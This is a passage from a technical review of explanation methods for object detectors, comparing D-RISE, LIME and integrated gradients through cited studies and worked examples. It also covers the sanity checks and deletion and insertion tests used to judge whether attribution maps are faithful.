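To look for general patterns, Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the map around every detection of a class, resized the crops and averaged them. On average, the upper body was brightest for people, and the whole animal was bright for giraffes. For sinks, the area above the box stood out. COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had evidently learned that the two appear together. The result for people fits poorly with the SODEx study, in which legs were important, though the studies used different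 detectors and selected images differently.

Individual maps suggested reasons for the detector's mistakes. An umbrella's handle had stretched its bounding box, and the surroundings of a television had led the detector, in part, to mislabel it as a microwave. When the detector missed a backpack, the map for the annotated box still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the model had responded to some of the evidence for a backpack.

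The best support for these readings is a test in which the cause was known. The researchers added a coloured marker to a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the modified dataset. On unmarked images, its accuracy for the two classes fell by a relative 11% and 13%, so the detector had learned to depend on the marker. When they moved the marker into the background, the model sometimes detected a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the marker. D-RISE can therefore find a planted shortcut outside the object. Natural context may be harder to find because it is usually less compact than a coloured dot.

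#### Random patches against image segments

A newer comparison favours regions that follow the image. In *D-CRISP*, Andres and Del Ser (2025) tested D-RISE and several related methods on YOLOv8 with COCO. D-RISE came last on all four of the main measures. The brightest pixel in its saliency map fell inside the box in 91.1% of cases, against 98.4% for D-MFPP, which hides superpixels of several sizes. With 500 masks instead of 5,000, D-RISE dropped to 73.6% and D-MFPP only to 96.8%.

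A single segment can mix relevant and irrelevant pixels. In a photograph of a person reflected in a mirror, the segment-based maps tended to cover the whole mirror, while D-RISE focused more on the head. Andres and Del Ser combine random masks with masks made from superpixels. Their method roughly matched D-MFPP when a quarter of the masks were random.

### Dependence on superpixels

LIME gives each superpixel a single coefficient, so it can't separate a ski from the snow beside it when one superpixel covers both. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that the usual superpixel algorithms make poor regions when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, or when it contains patterns like zebra stripes. It lets the user draw the regions by hand instead. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a study of biological images, LIME highlighted more irrelevant areas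 with the quickshift algorithm than with any of the three alternatives.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces superpixels with segments from SAM, the predecessor of the SAM 3 model described earlier. Its method, DSEG-LIME, drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where a car, for example, is the parent of its doors and windscreen. It runs LIME on the largest segments first. The user can then split the most important ones into their parts and run LIME again.

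They tested this on an image classifier with 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the segments that LIME highlighted changed the predicted class in 72 of the 100 images with SAM's segments, compared with 33 to 44 with segments from four conventional algorithms. The highlighted regions were somewhat larger with SAM, which may account for part of the difference. When the researchers removed segments one at a time, plain LIME did worse with SAM than with SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but the other LIME variants did better with SAM. In a study with 87 participants, ratings of SAM's explanations averaged 4.16 out of 5, and the next best averaged 3.25. People may prefer regions that look like objects, so the ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

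Larger segments also reduce the splitting problem, since a single essential region gets the full coefficient instead of 1/2^(p−1). But if one segment covers the entire skier, LIME can only show that the skier's pixels matter for detecting the skier. For a detector, the useful information would come from the second round, which uses smaller parts. With an instance segmentation model, an improvement that takes less computation is to cut ordinary superpixels along the edge of the predicted mask, so that none contains both object and background.

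### Sampling noise

Two LIME runs on the same detection use different random images and give different coefficients. Suppose the target score varies between altered images with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a run uses 1,000 images and each superpixel is visible in about half of them, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 0.02. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.03 could easily drop out of the top five in the next run. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

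Theory gives little practical guidance on how many images LIME needs. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge, but the number of images in their guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. For 100 superpixels, that factor alone is 10¹⁴. In the corresponding guarantee in *GLIME* (2023), the number of images grows exponentially. Both numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and LIME often works with far fewer images.

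*S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test during the run to decide whether it needs more samples for a stable result. DLIME removes the randomness. As *S-LIME* describes it, DLIME clusters existing training data and fits the explanation to real examples near the one in question, so it needs access to the training data and enough nearby examples. DLIME was mainly a method for tabular data, but Zhou and colleagues describe the version in their comparison as a deterministic way of generating altered images. A repeatable explanation can still be wrong. Fixing the random seed of ordinary LIME would also make its explanations repeatable, but they would contain the same error every time.

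The choice of LIME variant may matter less than the number of regions. Knab and colleagues ran each explanation 16 times with about 21 segments and 256 altered images. The coefficients' average standard deviation was between 0.010 and 0.012 for plain LIME, S-LIME, GLIME and a Bayesian variant. For a detection, the simplest safeguard is to run LIME several times and ignore superpixels whose coefficients change sign between runs.

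### The fill colour

LIME hides a region by replacing its pixels, and the replacement also affects the model's output. The default fill is the superpixel's own average colour, which hardly alters a region that is already uniform, such as the plain white side of a bus. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a region can get a coefficient near zero even if it is important. Integrated gradients has the same problem with black pixels when the baseline is black.

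A fixed grey or black fill removes the content but creates images unlike any in the training data. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that classifiers tend to label images with small missing squares as a maze or a crossword. The outline of the hidden area can also reveal the object. When sunglasses were masked exactly along their edges in black or grey, the classifier could still use the mask's shape. This problem is especially likely with object-shaped segments like SAM's. A detector may still recognise a grey silhouette of a skier as a person, which would make the skier's coefficient too small.

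Their remedy, layer masking, carries the mask through the network. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow border around the visible area with averages of neighbouring values so that no artificial edge appears. It also discards results that depend only on hidden pixels. To test the effect on LIME, they explained a ResNet-50 classifier's predictions for 512 images, then greyed out the 20 segments LIME ranked most important in each. The table gives the remaining accuracy, which should be low if LIME found the right segments.

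| How LIME hid the regions | Quickshift | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| Grey | 0.348 | 0.609 | 0.574 |
| Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.334 | 0.406 |

Layer masking performed best even though the final test used grey, which should have favoured the grey version of LIME. However, layer masking needs access to the network's layers, so LIME loses its main practical advantage. Using it on Mask R-CNN would also mean carrying the mask through the region proposal network and RoIAlign, which Balasubramanian and Feizi did not attempt.

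*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) treats the model as a black box and fills the hidden regions with realistic content from an image generator. The generator may restore the feature that was supposed to be hidden. If the hidden region is a dog's snout, for example, the generator will most likely draw another snout. Without a generator, a user can run LIME once with the average colour as the fill and once with a fixed colour. If a region matters in only one of the runs, its coefficient is probably due to the fill colour.

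### Interactions between regions

A linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't express that two regions only matter together. Suppose one detector fires only when both skis are visible, and another fires when either is. If each superpixel has an even chance of being visible, LIME gives each ski a coefficient of 0.5 in both cases. The two maps are identical, even though only the second detector would fire on a photograph with one ski.

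Changing the hiding rate distinguishes the two detectors. If each superpixel stays visible with probability q, the coefficient of each ski is q for the detector that needs both skis and 1 − q for the detector that needs either. At q = 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.1. A high q also helps with small objects, which may otherwise vanish from nearly every altered image and leave LIME with almost nothing but zero scores to fit. But it also makes LIME less sensitive to redundant evidence, which is a milder form of the problem gradients have with flat responses.

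Adding a term for every pair of superpixels to the linear model is rarely practical. With 100 superpixels there are 4,950 pairs, more than the default number of altered images. Testing one suspicious pair takes only four runs of the detector:

I = T(both shown) − T(first hidden) − T(second hidden) + T(both hidden)

For the skis, this might be 0.99 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.05 = −0.92. A strongly negative value means that either region is enough for the detection without the other, while a strongly positive one means that the detection requires both.

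Some model behaviour can't be explained by any combination of superpixels. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no single region is responsible. A detector that finds skis more readily in cold, bluish light would pose the same problem. The paper suggests measuring how well the linear model predicts the scores of the altered images and showing the result to the user. For the detector that needs both skis, a linear model explains two thirds of the variation at q = 0.5. If the detector needs four regions at once, the figure drops to 27%, which is too low for the coefficients to be reliable.

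## The three methods on the same detection

Applied to one detection, the three methods can give three different answers without any of them being miscalculated. An example with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let a and b be two parts of an object, each with a value of 1 when fully visible and 0 in the baseline, and let the detection's score be

T(a, b) = min(1, 0.8a + 0.6b)

Both parts are visible in the real image, so the sum is 1.4 and the cap lowers the score to 1. The cap is a crude version of how a sigmoid flattens at the top.

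**Jacobian saliency** is 0 for both parts. Part a could fade to 0.5, or part b to 1/3, before the score began to fall, so a tiny change to either has no effect.

**Integrated gradients** moves both parts from 0 to 1 together, so the score along the path is min(1, 1.4α). It rises until α = 1/1.4 = 0.714 and then stays flat. The gradient is (0.8, 0.6) on the rising stretch and zero afterwards, which gives

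IG of a = 0.714 × 0.8 = 0.571

IG of b = 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.429

The two add up to 1, the whole change in the score.

**LIME** hides each part completely or not at all, so it can produce only four images:

| Visible parts | Score | Score if the detector reports nothing below 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 0.6 | 0 |
| a only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the four images have equal weight, the coefficient of a part is the average of its effect with the other part visible and its effect with the other part hidden. Without the threshold,

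coefficient of a = ½[(1 − 0.6) + (0.8 − 0)] = 0.6

coefficient of b = ½[(1 − 0.8) + (0.6 − 0)] = 0.4

The intercept is the mean score minus half the sum of the coefficients, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. These coefficients also add up to 1, but only because there are two regions.

All of the disagreement comes from the cap. Without it the score is linear, and all three methods give 0.8 and 0.6.

Equal weights are a simplification, but a fair one for an image with 100 superpixels. If the image had only two, LIME would by default give almost no weight to the version with both hidden. The coefficients would be about 0.4 and 0.2, the losses from hiding each part on its own.

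### Adding a detection threshold

Now let the detector report nothing below 0.65. Part b alone scores 0.6, so that detection disappears and LIME records a zero. The coefficients become

coefficient of a = ½[(1 − 0) + (0.8 − 0)] = 0.9

coefficient of b = ½[(1 − 0.8) + (0 − 0)] = 0.1

This is a reasonable description of the final output. Hiding a removes the detection, while hiding b only lowers its score to 0.8.

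The Jacobian is still 0 and 0. For integrated gradients, the score is now zero until 1.4α reaches 0.65, at α = 0.464. There it jumps to 0.65, and then it climbs to 1 at α = 0.714. The gradient is nonzero only on that last stretch, a quarter of the path:

IG of a = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

IG of b = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

These add up to 0.35, although the score changed by 1. The missing 0.65 is the jump. More steps will not recover it, because the gradient is zero just before the jump and (0.8, 0.6) just after it, and neither value reflects the jump's size. The user can therefore tell the two kinds of completeness gap apart by increasing the number of steps, which shrinks a numerical error but not a gap left by a jump.

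*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) shows how to credit the jump separately in credit-scoring models, many of which contain decision trees. It proves that the division of this credit among the inputs is unique when each boundary where the score jumps is perpendicular to an input axis, as in a decision tree. The proof doesn't cover the boundary in the example, which is the slanted line 0.8a + 0.6b = 0.65. If a steep ramp parallel to the line replaces the jump, a gets 0.371 of the missing 0.65 and b gets 0.279, which restores the original 0.571 and 0.429. But a fine staircase approximates the line just as well, and it would give the entire 0.65 to either a or b, depending on which face of a step the path crosses. A detector's threshold depends on thousands of pixels at once, so its boundaries are usually slanted.

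Even the restored values would not show that b alone fails to produce a detection. a and b always have equal strength along the straight path, so no image on it contains only one of them. LIME does test images that contain only one.

LIME's coefficients depend heavily on the threshold, however. At 0.55, part b alone passes and the coefficients return to 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.85, neither part passes alone and the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, so a no longer looks more important than b. The underlying score is the same in all three cases. A LIME map of final detections should therefore be labeled with its confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold to about 0.01 during the LIME run removes most of the effect. Integrated gradients needs a score from before the threshold is applied, so its map doesn't quite explain why the detector reported the object.

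Det-LIME's scoring rule has a cap and a jump. Zhou and colleagues added the cap so that one very confident detection wouldn't dominate the total for all the animals in an image.

### When LIME resembles integrated gradients

In the version without a threshold, LIME's 0.6 and 0.4 are close to integrated gradients' 0.571 and 0.429. More generally, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients converge to a limit that is additive, as integrated gradients is. In that limit, the coefficients for a sum of two scores are the sums of the coefficients for each score. Their proof of convergence assumes a bounded score and a fit with no penalty on large coefficients.

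For a linear score, T = Σ λᵤxᵤ, the limit has a simple form:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ(xᵤ − x′ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

Here x′ is the image with every superpixel replaced by its fill colour. Integrated gradients gives exactly the same result if x′ is the baseline and the user adds up the attributions within the superpixel.

For neural networks, which aren't linear, the connection is an experimental finding rather than a theorem. Garreau and Mardaoui approximated each network by a linear function whose slopes were the average gradients between x′ and x, which again gives integrated gradients summed over superpixels. They then compared the approximation's five highest-ranked superpixels with LIME's top five, on 1,000 images per classifier. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

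| Classifier | Images | Overlap of the top fives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Random lists would score about 0.05, so even 0.35 is a real resemblance. A score of 0.35 means the two lists typically shared two or three of their five superpixels. Even where the lists matched, the coefficients often differed considerably.

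I would not expect the resemblance to carry over to detectors without some care.

The overlap fell as the networks got larger, and detectors are large. The connection also requires a smooth score. Garreau and Mardaoui give the example of a random forest, whose gradient is zero everywhere, so integrated gradients returns only zeros while LIME still returns coefficients. Thresholds, non-maximum suppression and matching also make a detector's final score jump, which is why one method gave 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above and the other gave 0.2 and 0.15. Using a raw logit from a frozen proposal removes the jumps, but the network is just as deep.

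The baseline also has to match. If integrated gradients starts from a black image and LIME uses average-colour fills, the two methods compare the original image with different baselines.

#### Pooling gradients over superpixels

One approximation omits the path and needs less computation. In *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019) cut the image into LIME's superpixels, ran one forward and one backward pass, and ranked the superpixels by the sum of the absolute pixel scores inside each. They tried this with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and several other pixel scores.

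The rankings were tested by removing the highest-ranked superpixels until a VGG16 classifier got the image wrong. That took 14.2% of the superpixels with the plain gradient, 11.4% with guided backpropagation, 13.1% with LIME on 50 altered images and 6.9% with LIME on 1,000. A random order took 34.5%. One backward pass therefore ranked the superpixels roughly as well as LIME on 50 to 75 altered images, which is useful for video or a quick first look but much less accurate than a full LIME run.

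Hartley and colleagues tested image and video classifiers, not detectors. Guided backpropagation was the most consistent of the pixel scores across their three networks, but this calls for caution because its maps hardly depend on the class. Absolute values discard evidence against a detection, and a plain sum favours large superpixels. Pooling also doesn't help where the response is flat, because it would add up zeros, as in the two-part example. Summing signed integrated gradients over the superpixels keeps the signs and avoids the flat response, and Garreau and Mardaoui needed only 20 steps for it.

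### The methods side by side

| | Jacobian saliency | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | Which tiny pixel changes would move the score? | How much did each pixel contribute to the change from the baseline? | How much does showing a region raise the score, on average, while other regions are hidden at random? |
| Unit | Pixel | Pixel | Region |
| Meaning of a positive value | Raising the pixel's value raises the score; most displays drop the sign | The pixel's change from the baseline raised the score | Showing the region raises the score |
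| Model access | Gradients | Gradients, and a score that exists for every blend | Inputs and outputs only |
| Model runs | About 1, forward and backward | About 50, forward and backward | About 1,000, forward only |
| Arbitrary choices | How to combine colours and rescale for display | Baseline, path, number of steps | Superpixels, fill colour, hiding rate, weights, matching rule |
| Typical failure | Almost nothing on a confident detection | Speckle, missed jumps, blindness to the baseline colour | Sampling noise, regions that mix object and background, unnatural images |

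Some of the differences in time are smaller than the differences in the number of runs. In Katakam's test on a ResNet-18 classifier, integrated gradients with 50 steps took 132 milliseconds per image, 12 times as long as the 11 milliseconds for a single gradient. The comparison also depends on the number of detections. For an image with 20 detections, integrated gradients needs 20 × 50 = 1,000 gradient computations, while LIME can reuse the same 1,000 altered images for all 20.

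### What disagreement means

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost all considered the raw values incomparable. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

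Comparing signs is risky with images, because a negative derivative on dark skis is compatible with a positive LIME coefficient for the same skis.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why disagreement is normal. They show that all three methods approximate the original model with a linear one, but over different sets of inputs: tiny changes for the gradient, scaled copies for integrated gradients, and on-off combinations for LIME. They also prove that if the original model isn't linear, a fit that is accurate on one set of inputs will always be inaccurate on some other set. The two-part score, for example, is flat right next to the image, rises in the ratio 4:3 along the path, and behaves differently again across the four on-off images.

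*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further, arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of hiding features. That seems too strict. A gradient of 0 and an integrated gradient of 0.571 show that the score is flat near the image but rose along the path from the baseline. This disagreement is informative about the detector, though it isn't evidence that either map is wrong.

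The survey also proposes a procedure for investigating disagreements. Adapted to integrated gradients and LIME on a detector, it would look like this:

1. Give both methods the same target score, from the same side of the threshold.
2. Add up the signed integrated gradients within LIME's superpixels.
3. Use LIME's fully hidden image as the baseline.
4. Measure the error of each method, with the completeness gap for integrated gradients and repeated runs for LIME.

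Step 4 alone can settle the question. On VGG16, Hartley and colleagues found that LIME chose the same top superpixel with 500 altered images as with 1,000 in only 77% of cases. If LIME's top region often changes between runs, it means little that integrated gradients gives a different one.

### What agreement means

Two maps may agree because both methods miss the same feature. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and LIME with a black fill both assign zero attribution to black skis, whether or not the detector uses them.

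They can also agree because both average over effects that cancel. Take the score

T(a, b) = 1 − a − b + 2ab

It is 1 when both parts are visible or neither is, and 0 when only one is. Integrated gradients gives 0 and 0, because the negative gradients on the first half of the path cancel the positive ones on the second. LIME also gives 0 and 0, since showing a part raises the score by 1 if the other is visible and lowers it by 1 if not. Yet hiding either part in the real image removes the detection. Here the plain gradient, at 1 and 1, is the most useful of the three. (A careful user would notice that the baseline scores 1, which makes it a poor baseline.)

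Katakam's small test images included a task of this type, in which the class depended on a combination of pixel values rather than any single one. No method he tested reached a mean IoU above 0.01 with the informative pixels. Still, the brightest pixel in the plain gradient and integrated gradients maps fell on the informative shape in about 20% of images, compared with 5% for random maps. He did not test LIME.

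In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit for methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and add up correctly over separate inputs. Two models can have identical attributions for an input and behave completely differently when that input changes slightly. Without further assumptions about the model, a user who infers its local behaviour from the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. A positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the input raises the score, and a zero doesn't imply that the input is irrelevant. The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it doesn't mean that every map is useless, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight real datasets of tables and images.

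Their alternative is to choose a specific question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For the two-part detection with the 0.65 threshold, two extra runs are enough to show that hiding part a removes the detection and hiding part b lowers its score to 0.8. When there are a hundred regions, a map is still useful for choosing which to hide first.

Direct tests can conflict as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different definitions of faithfulness can lead to opposite choices of explanation for the same output. One definition tests whether the highlighted regions are enough to support the prediction, and another tests whether the prediction depends on them. If a detector needs only one of two skis, a map that highlights the left ski passes the first test because that ski alone keeps the detection, but fails the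 second because hiding that ski changes nothing.

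## Testing whether the maps are faithful

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a detection, so researchers test maps for faithfulness indirectly. Each test reveals only some kinds of failure.

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result suggests | What else gets a good result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight randomization | Replaces trained weights with random ones and makes the map again | The map depends on what the model learned | Noise that changes with the weights |
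| Label randomization | Trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares the maps | The map depends on the link between images and labels | Noise that differs between any two models |
| Deletion and insertion | Removes or restores pixels in the map's order and records the score | The score responds to the highlighted pixels | A copy of the object's mask |
| Localization | Measures how much of the map lies on the annotated object | The map belongs to the right object | An edge detector run inside the box |
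| Stability | Changes the image slightly and compares the maps | The map doesn't hinge on tiny details | A map that never changes |
| User preference | Asks people which map they find better | People can read the map | Any tidy outline of the object |

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed both randomization tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the weight test, they replaced the weights with random values block by block, from the output layer down to the input, and made a new map after each step. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that is useful for debugging should change a great deal.

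The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. This fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation partly copies the image.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the maps' values. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps, which measures how similarly they order the pixels, reflected this similarity when it used absolute values. With the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

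The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) explains the difference. With a black baseline, it makes the attributions of bright pixels larger even when the weights are random, so the absolute values mostly show the photograph's brightness. The signs still depend on the network, so a display that drops them discards the part of the map that passed the test.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized them well enough to exceed 95% training accuracy. Its plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The integrated gradients map changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. They also ran a simple edge detector, which uses neither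 a model nor training data, and its output looked very similar to some of the maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the images. It combines two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random model, so both methods passed and the test gave no reason to prefer either. This is a fair criticism of the original images, but it reassures users of a detector less than users of a classifier, because the detection's box already picks out one object and the harder problem is to find the evidence for the class within and around it.

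A map that passes either test depends on the model, but it may still describe the model incorrectly. *READ* (2026) still uses these tests, checking whether maps for video models change with the weights and the target class. Its controls, a map of the image centre and a random map, don't change in either check.

LIME passes the weight test almost automatically, because a detector with random weights rarely reports the original object. The matched score is then zero for nearly every altered image, so the coefficients are zero too.

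For Mask R-CNN, randomizing one head at a time would be a more precise test. With the box and class frozen, the mask logits don't depend on the class head. Randomizing the class head should therefore change the map for the class logit and leave the map for the mask logits identical. Any other result points to a bug in the wrapper.

### The 2023 tests on box detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied both tests to detectors. It covered guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, but not the plain gradient or LIME.

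The weight test covered Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, and 15 random COCO test images. The researchers randomized the weights from the last layers backwards and judged the maps by eye. Each combination of detector and method gained a point for every statement below that was true of the fully randomized model's map, and lost a point for every one that was false:

- It doesn't look like the output of an edge detector.
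- It doesn't highlight only the object in question.
- It highlights more than one object.
- Its texture differs from that of the trained model's map.
- It has no artefacts, such as a checkerboard.
- Its range of values differs from that of the trained model's map.

A combination that met at least one criterion got an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
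| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation + SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A method scores +1 for each criterion it passes and −1 for each it fails, so each failure lowers its total by two points. On SSD, every method failed the edge-detector criterion. On Faster R-CNN, all four methods produced checkerboard artefacts, and the two guided versions also failed on texture and on highlighting more than one object. The checkerboard pattern also inflated SSIM, the study's numerical measure of similarity, for guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, because the trained and randomized models produced similar grids.

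Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. The table fits that conclusion, but EfficientDet's row of sevens is less impressive than it looks. EfficientDet has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation returns roughly the plain gradient, which had already passed the test on classifiers. The scoring also counts one observation twice, because it treats highlighting several objects and highlighting only one as separate criteria, although a map can't do both.

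The paper is inconsistent about which combinations pass. The scoring rule requires meeting only one criterion, so all 12 combinations pass, which matches the results section. But the figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. The conclusion describes SSD's explanations as insensitive to the weights and EfficientDet's as the only ones that passed both tests. The reported experiments can't support the claim about EfficientDet, because the researchers ran the label test only on a version of SSD.

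For the label test, they trained two copies of this SSD on sonar images of marine debris. The first learned from the correct annotations, and the second from random class labels and noisy box coordinates until the second's average precision on the training images reached 80%. All four methods gave different maps for the two copies, so none failed the test. The maps differed substantially for a chain but only in texture and strength for another object, so the researchers recommended testing each class separately. In their three examples for smoothed integrated gradients, the largest values in the two maps differed by about 13 orders of magnitude, which the usual rescaling would hide completely.

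These scores show that a Faster R-CNN map can keep a conspicuous pattern after the model has lost everything it learned. This matters for Mask R-CNN, which shares most of Faster R-CNN's architecture. A numerical comparison of signed maps on several hundred detections would be much stronger evidence.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes pixels from the image in the map's order, starting with the highest attribution, and records the target score as it falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If D(q) is the score after removing a fraction q of the pixels, and I(q) is the score after restoring a fraction q, the summaries are the areas under the two curves:

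Deletion = ∫₀¹ D(q) dq, where lower is better

Insertion = ∫₀¹ I(q) dq, where higher is better

Suppose a detection scores 0.97. Removing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pixels lowers the score to 0.30, 0.05, 0 and 0 with one map, and to 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0 with another. With straight lines between points, the areas under the two curves are 0.21 and 0.55, so the first map is better at finding pixels that the detection needs.

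Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first produces exactly the same images as insertion when the ranking and fill are the same, so *READ* does not include it as a third test.

The best-known objection is that the altered images don't resemble the training data. Replacing a quarter of a photograph's pixels with grey specks may lower the skis' score because the specks disrupt the backbone's processing, even if the replaced pixels carried no evidence for skis. Filling the gaps with an image generator keeps the images closer to real photographs but, as with LIME, may put the skis back. Retraining the detector on altered images removes the mismatch, but the test then evaluates a different detector from the one that made the detection.

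*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion check whether the remaining pixels produce the expected score, but not whether the model computes it in the same way as before. For example, a few restored pixels might raise the skis' score through internal features that contributed little to the original detection.

Methods can also score well by optimizing nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that the methods with the highest insertion and deletion scores search for the best regions by masking the image and running the model. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the score most, then repeats. With the 64 regions used in their classifier experiments, that takes up to 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs. In one example with a multimodal language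 model, a better choice of starting regions raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. Such improvements show that a method is better at finding pixels that keep the score high when everything else is masked, but not that the same pixels mattered most in the unmasked image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports further measures, including a comparison with object outlines, to show that its results aren't artefacts of what it optimized.

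A map can get an excellent deletion score just by locating the detected object. Suppose the skis cover 2% of the image and a map ranks the pixels of the predicted mask first. If the detection score falls steadily from 0.97 to zero as those pixels are deleted, the area under the deletion curve is about 0.01, close to the best possible. Yet the map contains no information about why the model detected skis. An instance segmentation model supplies a mask with every detection, so the mask is a convenient control. An attribution method's deletion score is informative about the evidence the model used only if the method beats the mask, or at least ranks the pixels inside it better than chance.

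Some researchers avoid the problem by building a test whose correct map they know in advance. *AttributionLab* (2023) does this for classifiers and finds that LIME's faithfulness depends strongly on the regions it uses. SAM's segments gave substantially more faithful maps than two conventional segmentation algorithms, on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A low score for LIME in any of these tests may therefore be due to the superpixels.

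### DExT: 28 measures and a user study

*DExT* adapted deletion and insertion to box detectors. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same four methods and three detectors as in their randomization tests, and measured the effect on the output in two ways:

- The single-box setting follows one raw output position, so there is always a value to record.
- The realistic setting uses the final detections and looks for one of the same class whose IoU with the original box exceeds 0.9. If there is none, the class probability counts as zero.

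The second rule is strict. If a 100-pixel-wide box moves six pixels sideways, the IoU is 94/106 = 0.89, and the detection counts as lost. A drop on this measure can therefore mean either that the object disappeared or that its box moved slightly.

The researchers tracked seven effects, including the class probability, the IoU and the distance the box moved. They did this for two tests and two settings, giving 28 measures. The overall ranking uses only the eight based on the class probability and the IoU. The table adds up each method's ranks on those eight, so the best possible total is 8 and the worst is 32.

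| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Guided backpropagation + SmoothGrad | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad | 14 | 17 | 21 |

The published ranking puts plain guided backpropagation first on Faster R-CNN, but by the paper's own rule the smoothed version should rank first, with 13 against the plain version's 15. This correction strengthens the paper's claim that smoothed guided backpropagation is the best of the four methods overall.

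Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that all the methods performed similarly across the three detectors together. No method explained both the class and the box clearly better than the others on every detector. With guided backpropagation on EfficientDet, a map that merged the class and box explanations predicted changes in the class probability better than the class map did.

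Guided backpropagation does surprisingly well here, given that it failed the weight test on classifiers. The most likely explanation is that, on a detector with ReLUs, a guided map tends to outline the object, and deleting an object's outline lowers its score whether or not the map reflects what the model learned. Running an edge detector inside the box and putting its output through the same tests would show how much of the result comes from outlining the object.

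The user study had 52 participants, including researchers, engineers and office secretaries. Each compared seven pairs of maps, with the methods' names replaced by "Robot A" and "Robot B". This gave 364 comparisons, or about 20 for each pair of methods on each detector. The answers were converted into ratings with the Elo system from chess. Participants preferred smoothed guided backpropagation on EfficientDet and SSD, and smoothed integrated gradients on Faster R-CNN.

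The instructions probably influenced participants' answers. The instructions showed a map concentrated on a bowl as an example and described maps with many bright pixels outside the object as "highly noisy". A participant who had just read this would tend to mark down a map that correctly showed the model relying on context. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences are subjective and needn't match the true attributions.

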